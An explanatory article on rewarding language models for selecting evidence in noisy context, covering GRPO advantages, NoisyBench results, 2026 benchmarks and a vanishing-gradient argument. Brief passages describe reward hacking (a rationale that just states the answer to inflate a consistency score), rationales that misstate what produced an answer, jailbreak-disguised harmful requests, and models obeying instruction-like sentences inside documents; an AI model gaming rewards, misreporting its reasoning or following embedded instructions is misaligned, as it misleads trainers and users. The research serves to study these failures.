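# Rewarding Language Models for Finding Useful Evidence in Noisy Context

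## How language models are rewarded, and what a reward for evidence adds

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or a second model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This suits mathematics problems, which normally contain no irrelevant text. But the questions people give to language models often come with search results, old conversation or the output of software tools, and much of that text may be irrelevant or misleading.

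Several training designs from 2025 and 2026 therefore add an evidence reward, which rewards the model for the information it selects, quotes or paraphrases from the surrounding text (its context). *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) proposed one of them, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE).

### One question, four responses

In one of several failures that Lee and colleagues report, a model was given a set of documents and asked for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. One document listed Dell as the sixth largest company in Texas by revenue. Others described Lake Superior, a town in New York State and the cities of Tennessee. The model found the sentence about Texas and returned to it several times, but discussed Tennessee and the Great Lakes in between. It finally answered Austin, because Dell has its headquarters there. The expected answer was Fort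 Davis.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only the document about Dell's rank is useful and that the model must already know the towns of Texas. Everything else in the context is then a distractor, text that does not help answer the question. A passage about the lease on Dell's offices would be a hard negative, a distractor that resembles the question's subject and looks helpful. If the people who built the training data marked the sentence about Texas as the useful one, that sentence is the gold reference. Before answering, the model writes a rationale, which shows what it relied on and how it reasoned. A rollout is a complete response sampled during training, including both the rationale and the answer.

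Suppose the model produces four rollouts. The first quotes the sentence about Texas and answers Fort Davis. The second quotes the office lease but also answers Fort Davis, because the model learned in earlier training that Dell is a Texas company. We can call this the lucky guess, though "answer from memory" would often be more accurate. The third repeats the real failure, quoting the right sentence but answering Austin. The fourth quotes the passage on Tennessee and answers Nashville.

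An outcome reward gives 1 to both responses that end in Fort Davis and 0 to the other two. A short program can check answers that are numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free-form answers, designers use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. With either method, as Lee and colleagues point out, the reward is the same whether the model took a correct answer from the context or from memory. It is also the same whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or from following a distractor.

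### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of these designs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict the reward for a rollout, then compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of other rollouts for the same question.

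It does this in four steps. The model samples a group of rollouts for one question. A program or judge gives each rollout a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which yields the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Finally, it updates the model to make every token (a word or piece of a word) more probable if its rollout has a positive advantage, and less probable if the advantage is negative. It keeps these updates small by capping the size of each change and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

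For the Dell group, the outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If a rollout also earns an evidence reward of 1 for quoting the sentence about Texas, the totals become 2, 1, 1, 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Advantage, outcome reward alone | Evidence reward | Total | Advantage, both rewards |
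|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Texas sentence, answers Fort Davis | 1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Quotes office lease, answers Fort Davis | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes Texas sentence, answers Austin | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quotes Tennessee passage, answers Nashville | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

Under the outcome reward alone, training reinforces the lucky guess as much as the answer based on the document. It also discourages every token in the Austin response, including those that quote the right sentence, because one advantage applies to the whole rollout. With both rewards, the lucky guess and the Austin response each have an advantage of zero, so training no longer reinforces the guess or discourages a good quotation because a bad inference follows it.

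The designer can change these advantages by changing the weight of the evidence reward. If it counts half as much as the answer reward, the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the lucky guess is again mildly encouraged. *LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026), a design for long documents, gives most of the evidence reward only when the answer is also correct. At its settings, perfect evidence earns 1 with a right answer but 0.1 with a wrong one. The four totals would then be 2, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the Austin response would have an advantage of about −0.84, close to Nashville's −0.96. So in a mixed group, this design still strongly discourages a response that finds the right passage but then gives the wrong answer.

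If all four rollouts correctly answer Fort Davis, every outcome reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, even if it ignored the documents in half of its attempts. Evidence rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 change the totals to 2, 1, 2, 1 and the advantages to +1, −1, +1, −1, so training favors the rollouts that quote the useful sentence. The advantages are the same if all four answers are wrong, or if the evidence reward is worth only 0.1, since dividing by the standard deviation restores the difference to full size. Giving evidence a small weight therefore doesn't limit its influence on questions where all the answers earn the same outcome reward, because the evidence reward alone determines the direction of training on them.

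Such groups are common, especially when the group is small. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the rollouts in a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, are almost never all correct or all wrong. This happens 43% of the time in a group of eight, the size Chen and colleagues use, and 73% of the time in a group of three, the size in the RARE experiments. Such groups also become more common as the model learns. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 questions in groups of eight and finds that the share of groups without any signal climbs towards one as the simulated model masters the questions. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that, across its checkpoints of real training runs, performance falls as the share of questions with no correct rollout rises (a correlation of −0.86), although weaker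 models would fail on more questions anyway.

*DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. This is sensible under an outcome reward, because those groups provide no training signal. With an evidence reward, the same filter would discard useful groups, because rollouts with the same outcome can still earn different rewards for the evidence they find.

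Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, under a right-or-wrong reward, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. One correct answer among eight therefore has an advantage of √7, about 2.65, while each wrong answer has about −0.38. If the correct answer was a guess, that guess gets the most weight of any rollout in the group. If three of the seven wrong rollouts quoted the right passage and the guess did not, giving each of those three an evidence reward of 1 lowers the guess's advantage to +1, the same as theirs.

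### Three ways to score evidence

Designers can compute the evidence reward by comparing the evidence with a gold reference, asking a judge model to assess it, or measuring how useful it is. These methods differ mainly in what someone must know in advance.

Comparing the model's evidence with a gold reference needs the most preparation. Chen and colleagues divide the context into numbered passages and have the model list the ones it needs before it answers. They score the list with an F-score, which combines precision (the share of listed passages that are useful) with recall (the share of useful passages that are listed) and gives recall more weight. If two of twenty passages are useful, a model that lists those two and two others scores 0.83. A model that lists all twenty scores only 0.36, but it also has perfect recall, so recall alone would be a poor reward. RARE has the model copy or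 paraphrase the helpful information into a marked span instead of listing passage numbers. Because the wording may differ from the gold reference, a judge model decides whether the two match and awards 1 or 0.

The key is also the weak point, because it fixes in advance what counts as useful evidence for each training question. In both projects, another language model largely made that choice. A rollout that reaches the right answer through a different, equally good passage can miss the evidence reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes answer correctly from alternative evidence.

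Without a key, a judge model can score the evidence directly. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) does this with a reward model that keeps training alongside the model it grades. The score's usefulness depends on what the judge is given. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) rewards rationales for plausibility, as scored by VERA, a model that rates from 0 to 1 whether a statement makes sense. VERA receives the rationale without the question, so it could give a high score to a true sentence about Lake Superior when the question is about Dell.

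A computed measure of usefulness looks instead at what the evidence does to the probability of the right answer. Ramnath and colleagues have a reward of this sort too, which they call consistency. They train two reference models to answer the question, one that sees the rationale and one that does not, and take the difference between the probabilities that the two give to the correct answer:

consistency = P(correct answer | question, rationale) − P(correct answer | question)

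If a reference model gives "Fort Davis" a probability of 0.05 from the question alone and 0.45 with the sentence about Texas, the reward for that sentence is 0.40. The reward for a sentence about Lake Superior would presumably be close to zero. This method requires the correct answer, but no one has to label the useful passage. It also has weaknesses. When the reference model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, even the best evidence can't receive a reward above 0.05. And a rationale that only states "Fort Davis" will raise the probability substantially without giving any evidence.

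That last case is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. All three kinds of score allow some reward hacking. A separate problem is faithfulness, the degree to which the stated rationale describes what produced the answer. A model might quote the sentence about Texas and receive the evidence reward, but still take Fort Davis from memory.

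Evidence rewards are easy to confuse with rewards for each reasoning step, since both depend on more than the final answer and writers often describe both as rewarding the process. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-by-step version of GRPO. A reward model scores every step of a solution, the algorithm standardises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the standardised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Each step's score therefore counts towards the advantages of tokens in that step and earlier steps, but not later ones.

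The two rewards also score different things. A step reward measures whether each step in the reasoning is sound, while an evidence reward measures whether the model started from the right material. If a model wrongly starts from the passage about Tennessee, every later step toward the highest city in Tennessee can be sound, but the answer will be for the wrong state. An evidence reward would catch that mistake, but it doesn't penalize the leap from "Dell is based in Austin" to "Austin is the highest city". In its plain form, an evidence reward is also coarser than a step reward, because it is combined with the outcome reward into one total for the whole rollout. Even if the judge looks only at the quoted span, the resulting advantage applies to every token in the response.

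### Rationales as objects of reward before 2025

The idea of rewarding a rationale for its own qualities predates RARE. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), an influential method from 2022, still judged rationales by the answer alone. It had a model write rationales, then trained the model on those that led to a correct answer. Ramnath and colleagues argued that accuracy on the task is a poor measure of a rationale's quality. They first trained a small model of 0.7 billion parameters on rationales written by GPT-3, then rewarded it for plausibility, consistency and lack of repetition, as well as for correct answers. Their algorithm sorted sampled rationales by score, labelled each level of quality, and finally asked the model for text with the top labels.

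On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, accuracy rose from 57.6% with ordinary supervised training to 65.1% with the better variant. Human raters who saw both rationales preferred only the new one for 83% of the questions. The consistency score, which reflects how much the rationales help the reference models, rose only slightly, from −0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. There were no documents to search, so the rewards did not depend on distinguishing evidence from distractors.

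*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) removed the question and answer. Its model pauses after each token of ordinary web text, writes several short hidden rationales and then predicts the text that follows. Each rationale's reward is the log-probability of the true continuation given that rationale, minus its log-probability under the average prediction across all rationales sampled at the same place. This is a computed measure of usefulness, with the later text serving as the correct answer. It compares samples with one another much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. With no training on either test, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA. A rationale may contain anything that helps the prediction and need not quote the web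 text.

For RARE's practice of pointing to a source, Lee and colleagues say they drew on Cohere's documentation for Command R (2024), a commercial model built to answer from supplied documents and cite them, and on Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025). In such citation formats, the model shows which passage it relies on, mainly for the reader's benefit. When the model puts that passage in a marked place in its response, a judge model can read it during training and assign it a reward.

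## What benchmark tests show about misleading context

An evidence reward is worth the extra work only if irrelevant text makes models answer fewer questions correctly. Lee and colleagues measured this effect with a benchmark called NoisyBench, and the case for RARE depends on their results.

### How NoisyBench adds noise

NoisyBench takes eleven existing datasets and puts unhelpful text in front of their questions. The datasets cover four types of task:

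- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)**, in which a model answers from documents that a search system has found: SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue.
- **Reasoning:** AIME25 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH-Mini (logic).
- **Alignment:** BBQ, which checks for answers based on social stereotypes, and the Self-Awareness and Survival-Instinct sets, which look for potentially harmful attitudes in a model.
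- **Tool use:** the retail and airline parts of TauBench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent and has to use software tools correctly.

Every question appears in four settings, with 2,766 examples in each. The clean setting has no added text. The random-document setting draws on 100 unrelated documents, and the random-chat setting draws on 20 unrelated conversations between people and chatbots. The hard-negative setting uses passages already in the RAG datasets. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long documents close to the question's subject that were meant to leave its answer unchanged. A language model then checked that each document was consistent with the question and did not reveal the answer, which removed 2.7% of the samples. Most of the distractors are longer than 12,000 tokens.

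In many of these tasks, the added context contains nothing useful. An AIME problem is complete without it, so the model only has to ignore it. The RAG datasets are closer to the problem that evidence rewards address, because the answer depends on only some of the passages.

### What the scores show

Lee and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 and averaged the eleven scores with a harmonic mean. The last column below gives the fall in the arithmetic mean of the same scores.

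| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives | Fall under hard negatives, harmonic mean | Same fall, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30% | 21% |
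| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81% | 45% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. That figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the seven models, and is so high largely because the scores are averaged with a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of eleven scores is eleven divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero can outweigh the rest. Under hard negatives, this model's score on the TauBench retail tasks falls from 10.2 to 0.8, and the reciprocal of 0.8 makes up about 72% of the sum. Without the retail tasks, the harmonic mean falls from 41.5 to 20.3, or 51%. The arithmetic mean over all eleven datasets falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%.

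TauBench also has the strictest scoring of the eleven datasets. Lee and colleagues score it with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. For the other datasets they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's losses are easier to interpret because none of its scores is close to zero. Five datasets account for about 86% of the points it loses: MultihopRAG (84.0 to 33.0), MuSiQue (87.3 to 37.4), TauBench retail (74.8 to 25.2), BBEH-Mini (70.2 to 35.2) and BBQ (94.0 to 60.5). It drops only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25 and from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA. A high clean score does not guarantee robustness. Gemini-2.5-Pro has the best clean average, but gpt-oss-120b loses less and scores slightly higher under hard negatives.

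The paper claims that random distractors alone can cause misalignment, but its own table shows that the drops in BBQ scores it cites come from the hard-negative setting, which uses text that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote to resemble the question. In that setting, scores fall from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. With random documents the two models score 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat 84.0 and 85.0. The claim does have some support from another dataset, Survival-Instinct, where random chat lowers Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

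The GPQA-Diamond scores also seem inconsistent with the stated scoring rule. Lee and colleagues say they set k, the number of attempts per question, to 8 for datasets that do not define their own value. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing would get at least one of eight attempts right 90% of the time. Yet the 8B model scores 30.0 in the clean setting and 17.4 with random documents. Either the model very often gave no usable answer, or these are single-attempt scores.

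The measured effect of hard negatives also varies. On MuSiQue with hard negatives, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 scores 22.2 in the main results. In the training results, covered in the RARE section, the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 46.5 in the same setting, although the paper describes it as the same model. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (EAPO), a Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking model scores 60.0 on a long-context version of MuSiQue. Differences in prompts, passages and model releases could explain some of this variation, but it would still be unwise to treat any single NoisyBench percentage as a fixed property of a model.

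### How distractors change a model's behavior

To study how distractors change model behavior, Lee and colleagues put reasoning models inside an agent workflow, a program that lets a model plan in several steps and call tools such as a document retriever or a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models in the clean setting and worse in all three noisy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on tool output and that they treat an idea taken from a distractor at one step as an assumption at the next. A misled agent may also call the retriever again and bring in more irrelevant text. These explanations seem plausible, but the experiment compares only final scores, so it doesn't show which of them is responsible.

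Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five bins by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not lead to longer responses, so the extra reasoning seems to come from the similarity rather than the amount of text.

In another test, Lee and colleagues had the models answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. Without distractors, longer answers were worse on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but better on MuSiQue and TauBench retail. With hard negatives, longer answers were worse on every benchmark and for every model. Because the ranking compares answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the pattern. But the pattern doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A model that has already followed a distractor may write more because it keeps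 running into contradictions, as in the failed attempt at the Dell question.

As the number of hard negatives rose from zero to ten, the entropy of the models' output rose steadily. Higher entropy means that a model spreads its probability more widely over possible next tokens, so it is less confident. Lee and colleagues also measured attention, the weights with which a model combines information from earlier tokens, in Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They used simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant statistic added, such as the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams. The model placed much more attention on the added sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This links attention to error, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also attend to a sentence to rule it out.

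Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, distractors generally hurt larger models less, but the 14B and 32B models performed almost identically. Mixing types of distractor hurt performance more than any single type, even at the same total length. Noise also appeared to help one model refuse harmful requests. When Lee and colleagues disguised such requests to get past safety training, adding random documents raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%, without increasing its refusals of harmless questions. For gpt-oss-120b, however, the refusal rate fell from 82.3% to 75.9%.

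### Is finding the evidence the hard part?

When accuracy drops, the model may have missed the useful text, or found it and reasoned badly, and the drop alone doesn't show which. In the EAPO paper, Guan and colleagues tried to separate the two before training anything. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answer MuSiQue questions in four stages: analyze the question, quote evidence word for word, reason from the quotations, and answer.

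In Guan and colleagues' oracle test, the stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the evidence and the Qwen model did the rest of the task. The Qwen model scored 63.0% this way, compared with 45.0% in the paper's main results. From this and a second test, Guan and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is finding evidence, and that the model already reasons well enough once it has good evidence.

However, Gemini-2.5-Pro saw both the question and the correct answer when it chose the evidence. Suppose the Dell question came with a document that names Fort Davis as the highest city in Texas, along with similar documents for other states. An extractor that knew the answer could search for "Fort Davis" without working out which state the question was about. If its extract mentioned only one city, the Qwen model could answer correctly without connecting any facts. Choosing evidence this way therefore spares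 the Qwen model some of the reasoning as well as the searching. The 18-point gain is better read as an upper limit on what evidence can add than as an estimate of what a better search would achieve. A fairer test would use an extractor that sees only the question.

The result also includes wrong answers to 37% of the questions. Some of those may be due to grading errors or poor extracts, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing reasoning ability is enough.

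The second test is less exposed to this problem. The Qwen model produced three different sets of evidence for each question, and a separate model picked the best one without being told the answer. Using a reranker, which scores how well a text matches a question, improved the result by 5.5 points. A judge model improved it by 9.0 points, and a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, by 11.0. A strong judge might sometimes work out the answer and favor the evidence that fits it. Even so, the test shows that the model could often find better evidence than it would have used by default. An evidence reward depends on this ability because it can only reinforce good extracts that the model sometimes produces.

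Guan and colleagues then had a judge select among reasoning paths instead, which brought no gain. They take this as support for their conclusion, but their follow-up suggests a simpler explanation. With the evidence fixed, the reasoning paths in 96.5% of the sets shared the same core logic and conclusion, so the judge had almost nothing to choose between. The test shows that sampling the same model's reasoning again adds little, but not whether a better reasoner would get more out of the same evidence. One could test that by having a stronger model reason from the same quotations.

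### How models of 2026 compare

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones do considerably better on at least one kind of task. In *VELD-QA*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about real PDF documents, many over 100 pages long. Human annotators marked the pages that support each answer. In multi-page documents, these pages make up a median of 1.7% of the document. Comparing a model's score on the marked pages with its score on the whole document shows how much the score drops when the model has to find the evidence itself.

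| Model | Question only | Marked pages only | Whole document | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 73.9 | 53.2 | 20.7 |

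Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest NoisyBench score when the context is clean, loses 18 points here, about a quarter of its score. Claude Opus 5.5 loses 2.6 points, or about 3%. MUSE Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from 2026, loses more than Gemini does, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee a small loss.

The losses of the best models are probably somewhat larger than they look. A third of the questions in the full dataset are about charts in single-page documents, where the marked page is the whole document. If the test set has the same share, the loss on the remaining questions is about 4 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also read long documents in batches of pages and combined their findings, so they didn't have to handle all the irrelevant pages at once. But all nine models did this, so it doesn't explain why some lost so much less than others.

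The marked pages are a kind of oracle, because the annotators knew the answers. A whole page reveals less than a few chosen sentences, though, since the model still has to find the right table cell or chart line. Even with the marked pages, the best model gets about 18% of questions wrong. When Sourati and colleagues added accurate transcriptions of the tables to these pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13 to 14 points. For the strongest models, then, misreading the right page now causes more errors than failing to find it.

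*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) controls how misleading the extra context is, which VELD-QA does not. It adds whole documents to the one that contains the answer, either hard negatives on the same topic or random documents of similar length. With four hard negatives, gpt-5-mini fell from 76.3% to 70.7%, compared with 74.8% for four random documents. Grok-4.3 fell from 74.4% to 68.2% with four hard negatives, and gemini-3.5-flash only from 73.3% to 72.6%. Gemini-3.5-flash did slightly worse with four random documents than with four hard negatives. With 270 questions, differences this small are hard to separate from chance, though the gap between hard negatives and random documents is statistically significant for gpt-5-mini when Luo and colleagues pool the tests with two and four documents. Resemblance to the question does seem to matter beyond the added length, as Lee and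 colleagues argued, but these losses are far smaller than those on NoisyBench.

Smaller models remain easy to mislead under some conditions. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could already answer without context. They added one statement that supported a wrong answer. The statement was either false or a hard negative, meaning that it was true but about a different year, place or person.

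| Added context | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True statement about something else | 29.3% |
| False statement | 75.4% |
| True statement about something else, plus the correct information | 0.9% |
| False statement, plus the correct information | 21.0% |

Hard negatives rarely misled the models once the correct information was present. This result may differ so much from NoisyBench because these contexts were very short. False statements misled the models in a fifth of cases even then, and in 38.1% when the false statement came first. Resisting false statements is a different problem from picking out relevant text, because a false statement about the right subject looks as relevant as a true one. Models also chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when they saw only a statement that did not apply to the question, even though they correctly judged in a separate test that it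 did not apply. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first, so these rates may overstate how often they would fail in normal use.

In long contexts, a few hard negatives can do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the context at a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens, and varied the share of hard negatives among the distractors. Accuracy usually fell steeply as that share rose from 0 to 10% and only slightly after that. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suffered 58% of its total loss in the first tenth. They explain this with a formula for the attention that falls on the useful passage:

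attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

Here p is the share of distractors that are hard negatives. The distractors draw attention a if they are all weak and b if they are all hard negatives, and the rest of the prompt draws c. All three are measured relative to the attention drawn by the useful passage. Attention weights grow exponentially with how well a token matches the attention query, so b can be many times larger than a.

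Suppose b is 55 times a, and both are large enough for us to ignore the 1 and c. Replacing a tenth of the distractors with hard negatives then cuts attention on the useful passage to about 16% of its original level, and replacing all of them cuts it to about 2%. Removing half of the hard negatives from that last context raises it only to about 4%. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that most of the improvement from filtering the context came from shortening it, and that removing hard negatives helped substantially only when almost none were left. The formula describes attention at the moment of answering, so it does not cover a model that first copies the useful sentence into its rationale, which adds a second copy to the context but leaves the distractors in place.

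The type of task also matters. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on logic problems that required four chained deductions, with irrelevant rules added. Most models remained stable with 32 extra rules. With 128, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was among the weakest but still answered 80% correctly, whereas its performance fell by 80% on NoisyBench. Irrelevant rules are evidently easier to ignore than a long document written to resemble the question.

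Training can also make a model much less vulnerable to irrelevant context without rewarding it for finding evidence. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model (one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions), describes a test in which the added documents never contain the answer. These documents lowered the model's accuracy on factual questions by 30–40% relative to its score without context. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced that loss to 10%. The test measures only whether a model can ignore useless documents, since it never has to select useful ones.

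Robustness does not always improve with scale. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested open and proprietary models on reference texts that incidentally contained sentences phrased like instructions. Larger models were more likely to be distracted by these sentences, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found within the Qwen3 family. Models that are better at following instructions may also follow more of the instructions they should treat as document text. Agents constantly encounter such text in web pages and tool output, and agent tasks produced some of the largest losses on NoisyBench. The 2026 frontier models had small losses on VELD-QA, but that benchmark tests question answering about documents, so the results don't show how robust the same models are as agents.

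## What theory says about learning to select evidence from answer rewards alone

The EAPO tests suggest that a model finds better evidence in some attempts than in others. An outcome reward should therefore teach it which evidence to use, because responses with good evidence are more often correct. Chen and colleagues argue that this learning is far too slow when a question requires several passages at once. They support this with two propositions about the gradient, the rate at which the expected reward changes when training adjusts one of the model's parameters. If the gradient for selecting a passage is close to zero, training hardly changes how often the model selects it.

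### The vanishing-gradient argument

Chen and colleagues treat the response to a question Q with context X as two decisions, selecting a set of passages, Z, and then writing an answer, y:

P(Z, y | X, Q) = P(Z | X, Q) × P(y | X, Q, Z)

Each passage j has a logit s_j, a number that training can raise or lower. A higher logit makes the model more likely to select the passage. The variable z_j is 1 if the model selects passage j and 0 otherwise, and p_j is the probability that the model selects it.

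Let G be the set of passages that the question requires. Assumption 1 is that the expected answer reward depends only on which of them the model has selected:

expected answer reward, given Z = μ₀ + f(Z ∩ G)

Here Z ∩ G is the set of required passages in the selection, and μ₀ is the model's average reward when it selects none of them. The function f is the extra reward from selecting them. It is zero for an empty set and never falls when the model adds another required passage.

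The proof starts from a standard identity in reinforcement learning, by which the gradient for s_j equals the covariance between the reward and z_j. Since z_j is either 0 or 1, this works out as:

gradient = p_j(1 − p_j) × (average f with passage j − average f without it)

If the answer depends on a combination of passages, selecting one of them helps only when the others it depends on are already in the selection. Chen and colleagues call this the activation event, E_j. If passage j can add at most δ_j to the reward, Proposition 1 gives these limits:

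0 ≤ gradient ≤ p_j(1 − p_j) × δ_j × P(E_j)

When E_j is rare, selecting passage j almost never increases a rollout's reward, so the gradient is tiny even though the passage is essential.

Proposition 2 adds an evidence reward that pays an amount α_k for each required passage k in the selection:

gradient = answer gradient + α_j·p_j(1 − p_j) + sum over the other required passages k of α_k·Cov(z_k, z_j)

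The middle term doesn't depend on which other passages the model has selected. The last term is positive if the model tends to select passages j and k together, and zero if it selects them independently.

### An example with four passages

Suppose a question requires four passages and the model selects each independently with probability 0.1. Selecting all four raises the answer reward by 1, and selecting fewer adds nothing. For any one passage, the other three are all selected with probability 0.1³, or 0.001, so the answer reward's gradient for that passage is 0.09 × 0.001, or 0.00009. With an evidence reward, the gradient is 0.09 times the passage's weight. If each passage has a weight of 0.25, so that selecting all four also adds 1, the gradient is 0.0225, which is 250 times as large.

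The same difference appears in the rollouts. The model selects all four passages once in 10,000 attempts, so fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight rollouts contains a complete set. If the model can't answer without all four, every rollout in the remaining groups gets an answer reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Under the evidence reward, about 97% of groups contain rollouts with different scores.

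The gap closes as the model gets better at selecting:

| Probability of selecting each passage | Probability that the other three are present | Gradient from the answer reward | Gradient from the evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.0057 | 0.0525 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.0625 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.0720 | 0.0525 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.0656 | 0.0225 |

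Above a probability of about 0.63, the answer reward has the larger gradient, but training with it is slow to reach that point from low probabilities. If training follows these gradients exactly, with a fixed step size, raising all four probabilities from 0.1 to 0.5 takes more than 60 times as many updates with the answer reward as with the evidence reward.

Chen and colleagues extend their proof to GRPO, but only to the step that subtracts the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, but it also enlarges differences in the evidence reward, so it doesn't close the gap.

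### How much depends on the assumptions

The size of the problem depends heavily on how many of the passages a correct answer needs. The next table varies this number while keeping the four passages and the probability of 0.1. The evidence reward's gradient is 0.0225 in every case.

| Passages that are enough for a correct answer | Gradient from the answer reward |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.00009 |
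| Any three | 0.0024 |
| Any two | 0.0219 |
| Any one | 0.0656 |

If any two passages are enough, the model learns to select evidence about as fast from the answer reward as from the evidence reward. Proposition 1 still holds, but the activation event is no longer rare.

It can be hard to tell which case applies, as in a training example from Chen and colleagues. The question asks what caused the Mehrikans, a people in the novel *The Last American*, to disappear despite a naval victory. The key lists four of the document's passages, but one of them alone describes the harmful climate, the nervous diseases and a fall in population from ninety million to less than twelve million. A lenient judge might accept an answer taken from that passage, in which case the question belongs near the bottom of the table.

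Answering from memory makes the problem worse. If the model answers correctly from memory half of the time, a complete set of passages can raise the expected reward by only 0.5, which halves the gradient. Recall also adds noise. Nearly every group of eight now contains both right and wrong answers, so GRPO makes large updates, but almost all of the variation in reward comes from whether the model happened to recall the answer. The average gradient still favors the required passages, but training would need many more samples to separate that signal from the noise.

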